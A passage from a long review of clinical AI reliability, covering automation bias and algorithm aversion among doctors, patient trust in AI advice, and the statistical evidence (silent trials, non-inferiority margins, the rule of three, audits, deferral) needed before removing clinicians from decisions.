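Automation bias means following a system's output when it is wrong, or failing to look for what it missed. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a grade for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

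| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The second column shows under-reliance as well as accuracy. When the suggested grade was right, all three groups still gave a wrong one about a fifth of the time, which means they rejected good advice. The last column gives an upper limit on over-reliance, about 80% for the inexperienced radiologists and 55% for the very experienced. The true figures may be lower, since a radiologist could reject the wrong suggestion and then choose a different wrong grade. The inexperienced radiologists look a lot like Dr Brown in these results.

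The experiment had no readings without AI, so the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the AI's error rate was also far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. He treats the result as good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not as an estimate of how often it does so at work. Rarer errors might do less damage in total, but radiologists who almost never encounter them may also be less likely to notice them.

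Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured how clinicians performed alone. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate AI, and others with predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

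Without AI, the clinicians were 73% accurate. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3, about four times as much. If a hospital's software behaved like the standard model for most patients and like the biased models for the rest, it would lower clinicians' overall accuracy once the second group exceeded about one patient in five.

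Language models create the same problem and are more persuasive, because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could choose to read ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors were offered the original recommendations. The other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

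Doctors offered ChatGPT's original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only three cases contained errors, so the loss in each of those was probably about twice as large. Doctors could choose whether to read the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better without ChatGPT.

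An AI can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But the same readers examined the same cases both ways, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the fall.

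Bad advice from a colleague may mislead doctors nearly as easily as bad advice from an AI. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, however, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients, and an AI's suggestion significantly changed their choices, while information about what other doctors had prescribed did not. That doesn't establish that the doctors trusted the AI more than their colleagues, because the two effects may not be reliably different even though only one was statistically significant.

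### Does experience protect doctors?

Experience helped in the mammography experiment, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, was more encouraging. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) in 20 cases, with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless widening where one artery branches off another.

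Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI, but only 23% of the time with its false alarms on screen. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from just 30 ratings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The aneurysm result concerns false alarms, and in the mammography study, Dratsch and colleagues also found that experienced radiologists were much less inclined than novices to follow a suggestion that was too high. An expert can look at the marked spot, recognise a normal artery and move on. Her task is harder when the AI wrongly calls an image normal, because no spot is marked and she has to search the whole image.

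Among the intensive care doctors, clinical experience had no detectable relation to how they responded to the AI. This may be because a dose is harder to check quickly than a scan. A doctor can see that a supposed aneurysm is a normal branch, but a patient's chart doesn't show that a slightly lower dose would have been better. If so, a hospital shouldn't assume that its senior staff will be good at catching errors in every kind of AI advice.

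### Rejecting good advice

In algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, people reject a system's output even when they know it is more accurate than their own judgment. A joint statement by American, Canadian, European and Australasian radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, treats both as risks. Evidence of aversion among clinicians is harder to find than evidence of automation bias, partly because clinicians seldom know how their accuracy compares with the software's.

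The closest evidence is the experiment from the previous section, in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI that outperformed most of them. Bad experiences with older detection software may explain some of this reluctance. A senior radiologist who advised on *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* said that many colleagues had such experiences and might distrust newer AI as a result. This is one person's impression, but it seems plausible.

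Researchers often cite doctors' responses to drug-safety alerts as an example of too little trust. These alerts warn doctors when, for instance, they prescribe two drugs that interact badly. Wong and colleagues report that doctors override many of them, and that frequent, unspecific alerts cause fatigue and distrust. But a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors trust the alerts too little. If nine out of ten alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides 90% of them may be judging every alert correctly, or may be dismissing most without reading them and accepting the rest by chance.

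Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. Nurses and doctors who distrusted those alerts were largely right to do so. The hospitals that bought the program trusted it too much, and their staff couldn't easily correct that because each of them saw only one alert at a time, which made the program's overall accuracy hard to judge.

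The same person can show both automation bias and aversion. The radiologists in the mammography experiment rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and followed many of the wrong ones. Many doctors seem to have trouble telling good AI advice from bad, and changing their general attitude to AI wouldn't fix that. Asking whether they trust AI too much or too little overall is therefore misleading.

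### What doctors say about AI

Doctors express much less support for autonomy than their behaviour in these experiments might suggest. In a 2026 poll by Sermo, an online network for physicians, no respondents said AI should manage routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight. Ninety-nine per cent said physicians should keep final authority over its recommendations, and 92% thought its greatest value lay in reducing paperwork. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports these figures but omits how many physicians took part and how Sermo chose them.

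The poll is evidence of what those physicians think their profession should do, but it doesn't measure how reliable AI is or how much they rely on it. A doctor could sincerely want final authority over every prescription and still approve all 100 in her queue without reading them. Physicians also have a stake in the answer, because their income depends on their authority and they may be sued if the AI is wrong.

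Even doctors' reported use of AI is less cautious than the poll might suggest. eMarketer cites an AMA survey from March 2026 in which 30% of the physicians who used AI said it helped them create treatment plans, and 17% said it assisted with diagnosis. These figures are still self-reported, but they concern what doctors have done, and drafting a treatment plan goes well beyond paperwork.

The study of intensive care doctors compared their attitudes to AI with their behaviour. Doctors with more favourable views of AI were no more influenced by its suggestions than sceptical doctors. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the AI's explanations were also unrelated to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions. The study included 86 doctors, so it could have missed a weak link, but it gives little reason to rely on surveys instead of observing what doctors do.

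Opinions can also change after a short time using a system. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* asked clinicians how comfortable they would be using an AI that estimates the age of a fetus from ultrasound scans. Their average rating fell from 4.3 out of 5 before they tried it to 3.5 afterwards. The AI may have disappointed them, or they may have started with unrealistic hopes and then judged it more accurately. Comfort ratings can't show which explanation is correct because they don't measure whether the AI was right.

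### How patients judge advice

Patients have a harder time than doctors judging how much to trust AI, since most of them can't check a diagnosis. The results of two recent experiments on how patients cope with this seem at first to conflict.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people scenarios in which a patient received medical advice. Everyone read the same advice, but the researchers varied whether it supposedly came from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. Believing an AI had been involved made people rate the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and say they would be less willing to follow it.

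Shekar and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Physicians had sorted the AI's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. The participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from the AI. They rated its inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would act on the inaccurate ones.

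People in the first experiment reacted to the label, and people in the second had to rely on how the answer read. Neither is a good guide to whether the advice is correct. A company could avoid the prejudice against AI by leaving the label off, but its patients would then be just as ready to follow a bad answer as a good one. Adding the label would make patients more wary of accurate answers too. In terms of the earlier table, the label lowers people's trust without making them any more like Dr Adams.

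Both experiments measured what people said they would do about somebody else's problem. Real patients' behaviour is much less studied. In the Rwandan eye-screening trial described earlier, patients who heard the software's result immediately were more likely to attend their referral appointment than those who waited for a human grader. This suggests that a result from software doesn't deter patients from attending. The trial didn't measure whether they were more likely to attend when the software was right.

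Older surveys found that people accepted medical AI mainly as a helper. *Perceptions and Needs of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care to Increase Adoption* (Chew and Achananuparp, 2022) reviewed 26 studies published up to June 2021. In the studies that measured acceptance, more than half of the participants would accept AI, though in some cases only for minor conditions. In one survey, only a minority would rely solely on an app to assess their health, and in another, most preferred a diagnosis from a clinician and an AI together. But these surveys predate ChatGPT, and many participants had probably never discussed a symptom with a capable AI, so their answers may be a poor guide to what patients would accept now.

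### Does trust peak at moderate automation?

The preference for a combined diagnosis fits the popular idea that people trust a medical system most when it is partly automated. On this view, patients want both a machine's accuracy and a human's judgment.

The experiment in *Assessing Patient Trust in Automation in Health Care Systems* (Nare and Jurewicz, 2024) can be read as support. Twelve people in Oklahoma played patients arriving at an emergency department with possible heart trouble, and each went through three versions of the assessment. In one, they described their symptoms to a supposed clinician, who told them their level of risk. In another, they entered their symptoms on a tablet, which gave the result. In the third, the clinician helped them use the tablet and confirmed the result. After each assessment, they rated their trust in the result from 1 to 10.

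| How the patient was assessed | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Clinician only | 8.78 |
| Tablet, with a clinician confirming the result | 9.08 |
| Tablet only | 7.86 |

Partial automation got the highest average rating, but its lead over the clinician alone was only 0.3 points and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.34). If trust peaked at partial automation, it would be lower both with the clinician alone and with no clinician, and the experiment found a clear drop only with no clinician. The simpler reading is that people trusted a result more if a person had taken part in it. The clinician in the combined version also gave patients extra help with entering their symptoms, which may have raised their ratings as much as her check on the result did.

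The experiment also can't show whether trust was calibrated, because the tablet always gave the right answer. The lower score for the tablet alone arguably reflected too little trust, although the researchers had warned participants that it might make mistakes. If the tablet had been wrong half the time, a score of 7.86 would have been far too high.

Other evidence doesn't show a peak in the middle. In the experiment by Reis, Reis and Kunde, people rated advice from a physician working with AI as less reliable than advice from a physician alone, which is the opposite of what the idea predicts. *Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence Applications in Human Factors Health Care* (Asan and Choudhury, 2021) describes a survey of 102 caregivers for elderly people, in which those who trusted robots more wanted more automation. The level of automation people are comfortable with may therefore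 depend on how much they already trust machines, in which case no single level would suit everyone.

### Can explanations help?

The most common proposal for improving calibration is to have the AI explain its answers, so that users can spot bad reasoning. The experiment with biased models tested this by also showing half of the clinicians a heatmap, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the AI. For the biased models, the heatmap could reveal that the AI was responding to something irrelevant, such as the low bone density of a patient over 80.

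The heatmaps made little difference. Clinicians who saw them alongside the biased predictions still lost 9.1 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 11.3 for those who saw the predictions alone, and the difference could easily be due to chance. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to work out what it showed and then realise that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia. She might instead have assumed that the AI had found a pattern doctors had missed.

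Explanations added little even when the AI was helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction, but this further increase wasn't statistically significant. The intensive care doctors received simple explanations showing how much each piece of patient data had counted, and these didn't add to the AI's influence either.

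*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* was more positive, finding that explanations made people more accurate. But all the advice in that study was correct, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have looked like an improvement. Suppose an explanation led Dr Brown to follow 90% of recommendations instead of 80%, whether they were right or wrong. She would follow 72 of the 80 right ones, up from 64, but also 18 of the 20 wrong ones, up from 16. A study with only correct advice could not detect those extra errors.

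Sánchez suggests that an AI's output helps most when it is easier to check than to produce. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds. Checking a written argument for a diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making the diagnosis, and a doctor may be tempted to skip it if the argument sounds confident. This would explain why AI has improved detection in images more consistently than it has improved doctors' reasoning, though no study he reviewed tested the idea directly. The idea also suggests that an explanation should point to something the doctor can verify, such as the blood test behind a recommendation, and not just sound sensible.

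### Training, warnings and track records

Training hasn't yet proved to be a reliable defence. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including its errors, and the planted mistakes still misled many of them. But the trial had no comparison group of untrained doctors, who might have done much worse. As Sánchez notes, the trial shows that the course didn't prevent the problem, but it doesn't show that the course was useless.

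Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with a similar design, in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus a green-to-red traffic light and an accuracy rating from three other language models for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

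Unlike a general lecture, a warning that varies from case to case can show the doctor which answers to doubt. But this was a fairly easy test for the traffic light, because the researchers had put the errors into ChatGPT's answers themselves, and the other models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, in which case the light would stay green. That could leave the doctor more confident in the wrong answer than if she had seen no light at all. The trial also gave both cues together, so its results can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score.

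AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that Dratsch recommended a simpler version, in which the AI shows how confident it is in each suggestion. This helps only if the stated confidence is accurate, meaning that the AI is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. In research cited by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, even language models that performed well frequently overstated their confidence, left out important caveats or failed to pass uncertain cases to a clinician. In the radiology experiment from the previous section, uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate, so some doctors may need practice in using confidence figures.

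People can also learn how far to trust an AI by finding out how often it was right. The previous section described some evidence that feedback after each case improves the results of people working with AI. But too little feedback can mislead, as the mammography experiment shows. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row, and then the system was right in only 28 of the next 40 cases, or 70%. Ten correct answers are weak evidence of accuracy, since an AI that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right.

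A doctor who tries out new software on her first ten patients is in much the same position. She would need to see hundreds of cases to tell a 90% accurate system from a 95% accurate one, and far more to learn how accurate the software is for patients with kidney disease. A hospital could collect results from all its doctors and show her the software's record for patients like the one in front of her. Few evaluations currently provide such useful information. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis in which 83% of evaluations of AI agents measured technical correctness and only 30% measured human-centred factors. They also found that the usual benchmarks don't test whether users trust a system when they should.

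## What evidence of reliability would justify removing the clinician?

A health service can justify removing the clinician from a task if it expects patients to suffer no more harm than under the best care they would otherwise get. Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all bad outcomes, including those that result from doing too little. Without the AI, a patient might see a good doctor promptly, wait three months for an appointment, or get no care at all.

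### Compared with what?

The same software can meet this standard for one patient and fail it for another. The table uses invented figures for people with high blood pressure. Serious harms include strokes from too little treatment as well as falls and kidney damage from too much.

| Care | Serious harms per 10,000 patients per year |
|---|---|
| Doctor, seen promptly | 30 |
| Software alone | 34 |
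| Doctor, after a long wait | 38 |
| No treatment | 45 |

On these figures, the software would help people who face a long wait or would go untreated, but harm people who could see a doctor this week. If a clinic already runs the software with a doctor approving each dose, the unsupervised software should be compared with that supervised service, unless the clinic can't afford to keep the doctor and would otherwise close the service.

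At a November 2025 PHTI workshop, participants felt strongly that AI should compete with the care patients get today, and pointed out that only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend. They also warned that people could expect healthcare AI to be nearly perfect, as they do with self-driving cars, and not just better than humans. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) asks for outcomes at least comparable to established clinical practice. That test is fair for patients who have a doctor but too strict for those who don't. In the table, a regulator who insisted on it would leave untreated patients with 11 additional serious harms per 10,000 each year compared with what the software would cause.

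"Better than nothing" is a very easy test to pass. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) measured how often language models made potentially severe errors in clinical cases. The rate ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% depending on the model, while doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst model did better than doing nothing, but few hospitals would want a system that risked severe harm in a quarter of cases. A patient who has received an answer from software may also stop looking for a doctor. In that case the software has replaced delayed care, which might have been better, so comparing it with no care overstates its benefit.

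### Tests on old cases

Developers usually begin with a retrospective test, in which they run the software on stored cases. This is cheap, harms nobody and can cover thousands of patients. Its main weakness is that somebody has selected and cleaned up the cases, which is one reason the share of disease cases IDx-DR detected was about ten percentage points lower in clinics than in the laboratory.

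Tests that use stored questions can also hide how much the software's accuracy depends on where it is used. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested language models on current Australian clinical rules, and they scored between 51.5% and 92.7% without help. A few of the wrong answers gave an older Australian rule or another country's rule. Supplying the relevant rule changed model scores by as much as 36 points. A hospital therefore needs to test the complete product it plans to use, including any sources the product looks up, because the underlying model's score could be much higher or lower than the product's.

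Another problem is that the answer key often records what a doctor did. One participant in PHTI's workshop suggested asking whether the AI's output matches what we would expect of a physician. Agreement is easy to measure, but an output that matches a doctor's decision can still be wrong. Suppose doctors get some yes-or-no decision right in 90% of cases, and a hospital tests three programs by comparing their answers with the doctors' decisions.

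| Program | Correct | Agrees with the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the doctors, including their mistakes | 90% | 100% |
| Is never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Is right as often as the doctors but makes unrelated mistakes | 90% | 82% |

A hospital that required 95% agreement with its doctors would reject the perfect program and accept the copy. Low agreement is still a useful warning, since a program that agrees with doctors only 40% of the time probably has a serious fault. To find out who was right, the hospital could ask independent experts to judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the program. They should also judge some of the agreements, because the doctor and the program may both be wrong.

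Removing the doctor can also remove information that the software was using. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns that models that depend on test results may lack key inputs earlier in a patient's care, before anyone has suspected the disease and ordered the tests. For example, an order for a lung scan is a strong clue that a doctor suspects a blood clot. Software that learned from such records might seem good at detecting clots and then do badly in a clinic with no doctor to order the scan.

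### Running silently beside clinicians

In a silent trial, researchers run the finished software on live patient data but hide its output from the clinicians, who treat patients as usual. *STEP* (2026), which describes a system for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in Toronto that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones would need surgery. Its score measured how well it ranked kidneys that needed surgery above those that didn't, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged all 523 kidneys for surgery.

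The new patients were younger, and the affected kidney was more often on the right, but adjusting for these differences barely helped. The main cause was that the stored images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files, which look much the same to a person. After the team converted the new images, the score rose to 0.85, and a retrained version scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. No child had an unnecessary operation because of the fault, and the team would probably not have found it by testing on more of the old images.

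Melissa McCradden, one of Kwong's co-authors, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. There is a good case for this, since the burden of running a silent trial is small compared with the harm it can prevent.

But nobody acts on the software's output in a silent trial, so the trial can't show what would happen if they did. If the software would have doubled a patient's dose and her doctor left it alone, the researchers never learn whether the higher dose would have controlled her blood pressure or made her faint. They also learn little about how people will use the system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that slow computer systems delayed an AI adviser's advice at a Kenyan healthcare provider. Earlier tests hadn't revealed the delays,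 and the provider discovered them only after its clinicians began using the adviser.

### Trials with a margin

To learn what happens when the software acts, researchers have to let it treat patients, ideally in a randomised trial against usual care. This is often a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that the software isn't unacceptably worse, because its speed or cost alone may make it worth having. Before the trial starts, researchers choose a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept. They conclude that the software is non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the increase in harm lies below the margin.

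Suppose 2% of patients under usual care suffer serious harm within a year, and the margin is one percentage point. The table shows three possible results.

| Extra harm with software (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.6 to +0.6 | Non-inferior |
| 0.0 | −1.5 to +1.5 | Inconclusive, because the trial was too small |
| +0.6 | +0.3 to +0.9 | Non-inferior, but almost certainly more harmful |

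With the last result, a company could advertise its software as non-inferior even though the software seriously harmed about 6 more patients in every 1,000. If the usual rate of serious harm is 2%, a margin of one percentage point allows it to rise by half, so a health service should ask who chose the margin and why. No trial can rule out every possible increase in harm, but a small margin meets the standard of no greater expected harm only if another benefit, such as earlier treatment, is likely to prevent at least as much harm as the margin allows.

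Small margins require very large trials. If the software and usual care are equally safe, the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *m*²

where *p* is the usual rate of harm and *m* is the margin. With a 2% rate and a one-point margin, that is about 3,100 patients per group. Halving the margin raises it to about 12,300. For a harm that befalls 1 patient in 1,000, with a margin of 1 in 2,000, each group would need about 63,000 patients.

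A badly run non-inferiority trial can also make dangerous software look safe. If supervising doctors quietly correct the software's worst mistakes, or if patients in the software group also see their own doctors, the two groups end up with similar care and similar results. This mixing helps the software pass a non-inferiority trial, whereas it would count against a treatment in a trial meant to show that the treatment is better. Researchers should therefore report every time a supervisor stepped in and check whether the software would still pass with those cases counted as failures.

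Such trials are rare for the systems most relevant to this question. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed 8,532 registered studies and found almost no prospective evaluation of semi-autonomous or generative AI. Retinal screening, described earlier, is a partial exception.

### What happened to the patients

A trial's usefulness depends on which outcomes it measures. In the Kenyan trial described earlier, better notes didn't mean fewer treatment failures. For blood pressure software, researchers would need to count the serious harms themselves, along with emergency admissions.

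These outcomes are slow to appear and hard to interpret. A patient on too low a dose may not have a stroke for ten years, and by then nobody will be using the same software. Researchers can measure her blood pressure in the meantime, which is a reasonable substitute because lower pressure is known to prevent strokes. However, blood pressure readings can't reveal kidney damage. When an 80-year-old falls, it is often unclear whether her tablets were to blame. Patients who are harmed may also go to a different hospital, so a clinic that counts only its own records could miss the worst cases.

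Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research in which recalls of AI medical devices were concentrated among products that lacked clinical validation. Skipping validation seems to make recalls more likely, but those products may have differed in other ways that led to the recalls.

### No serious errors in 250 cases

Suppose a hospital reviews 250 of the software's decisions and finds no serious errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of *n* decisions in a row without a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

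*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Decisions reviewed, with no serious errors | 95% upper bound on the rate of serious error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

If a review of 250 decisions finds no serious errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the serious error rate is still about 1.2%. A clinic making 500 decisions a month therefore couldn't rule out six serious errors a month, though the true number may be much lower. One serious error in the review would raise the upper bound to about 1.9%.

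Whether 250 cases are enough depends on how often usual care leads to a serious error. If it does so in 1 decision in 50, then 250 cases without a serious error are fairly good evidence that the software does better. If the usual rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result is almost no evidence. It is therefore hard to show that software meets a near-perfect standard, even when it does. To support a claim of fewer than 1 serious error in 10,000 decisions, a developer would need about 30,000 reviewed decisions without one.

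Real datasets are often too small for much weaker claims. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), researchers tried to certify that AI systems made errors in no more than 1% of severe cases. None of their three medical datasets had enough severe cases to do this, even if the systems had made no errors. The COVID-19 dataset had 366, but certifying one candidate system would have taken at least 459, and considering the full set of candidates would have taken at least 1,233. These numbers are higher than the 300 the rule of three suggests because checking several claims at once requires stronger evidence for each.

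Testers can check for known dangers with far fewer cases. Suppose 1 patient in 100 takes a drug that interacts badly with the usual blood pressure tablets. Testers could put 300 such patients' records through the software. If it handled all 300 safely, its error rate for such patients would probably be below 1%, so this interaction would endanger fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients overall. Showing the same thing with ordinary cases would take 30,000. Developers can also make some errors impossible, for instance by fixing a maximum dose that the software can't exceed. Neither method protects patients from a danger that nobody has thought of, so testers still need a large number of ordinary cases.

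### What an audit would find

Once the software is acting alone, the hospital can have doctors check a sample of its decisions. Suppose it makes 500 decisions a month, doctors check 50 of them, and 1 decision in 1,000 is harmful. The doctors should expect to see one harmful decision every 20 months. In that time the software would have made 10,000 decisions and harmed about ten patients.

The auditors would have about a 55% chance of finding no harmful decisions in the first year. Finding none in 600 audited decisions would show only that the rate is probably below 0.5%, five times the true rate in this example, though a hospital might take it as proof of safety. The audit would also be slow to reveal a change. If an update tripled the rate of harm, the auditors would still expect to see only one case about every seven months.

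Doctors could find more errors by choosing which decisions to audit. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose concentrating checks on findings where an error would be most serious. If the riskiest 10% of decisions contained 80% of the harmful ones, auditing those would find a harmful one every two and a half months. The hospital should still check some decisions at random, because it may be wrong about which are risky. It should also investigate whenever a patient is admitted soon after a change of dose, which could reveal harm even if no one had audited her case.

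Automatic monitoring can miss problems too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study of AI agents, not specifically medical ones, in which no standard metric detected more than two of seven kinds of failure. In one case, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of the system's outputs collapsed. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis that found only 5% of evaluations of AI agents covered the agents' behavior over time.

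### Can deferral make the software safe enough?

A system that isn't accurate enough to decide every case might be accurate enough if it decides only the cases it is confident about. The share of cases it decides is called its coverage. In the earlier example of dividing cases with a doctor, the AI made far fewer errors of its own, but its coverage fell to 70%. This works only if the system is less confident when it is less accurate.

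In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested whether recent language models hold back from making a diagnosis when they should. They showed GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and a Qwen model a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of the available information about each of 50 synthetic patients, which made 200 situations. In each situation, a model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or pass the patient to a clinician. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. When the models had all the information, Gemini made a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen asked for more information half the time, although no more was available.

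Yang and Wu also gave Qwen a simpler choice between making a diagnosis and abstaining, and compared the results.

| Qwen's options | Diagnoses made | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 137 | 105 | 32 | 77% |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 108 | 78 | 30 | 72% |

With the extra options, Qwen avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but also lost 43 of its 105 correct ones, and it made some new diagnoses, both right and wrong. Overall, it diagnosed fewer cases with almost no gain in safety. The study was small, used invented patients and made the full comparison only for Qwen, which isn't among the strongest models. It also had no agreed standard for when a model should defer. But it does show that adding an option to refer to a doctor doesn't by itself make an AI safer.

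Other tests found models too willing to answer. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) removed essential details from medical exam questions and found that even accurate models often failed to abstain. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) deleted the correct answer from the options and added "I abstain", but leading models rarely chose it, even when they couldn't see the question. Exam questions may encourage guessing more than a clinic would, and Qwen abstained in nearly a third of Yang and Wu's situations. The tendency to answer therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and on how people ask, so a hospital has to measure it for its own system.

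*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of a model's uncertainty estimates varies with the medical specialty and the type of question. If a clinic used data from heart patients to set the threshold at which a model defers to a clinician, it couldn't assume that the same threshold would be safe for skin complaints.

Some developers run the model several times and defer if its answers differ. If a model gives two incompatible diagnoses for one patient, at least one must be wrong, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) combines a check for consistency over five runs with a statistical test on the cases the system accepts. To be certified as 95% accurate, the system needs at least 52 accepted cases without an error, and it fails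 with even one error in 60. Heavy deferral makes software safer but slows the collection of evidence about it, because only accepted cases count. A system that decided one case in five would need about 260 patients to reach 52 accepted cases.

The hospital also has to track outcomes for the deferred patients. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. Perhaps they took the abstention to mean that nothing was clearly wrong. If deferred patients do worse than they would have without the software, that harm belongs in the comparison with usual care, even though the software never made a decision about them.

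### How good evidence stops applying

A clean record for most patients may be weak evidence of reliability for a minority. Kwong and colleagues checked their kidney model separately for boys and girls, and its sensitivity for girls was 100%. But only six of the kidneys that needed surgery in that trial belonged to girls, and a model that misses nearly 40% of such cases could still detect all six. The blood pressure software would have the same problem. If 5% of its patients have kidney disease, 3,000 decisions without a serious error include only about 150 for those patients. The upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.1% overall but 2% for them.

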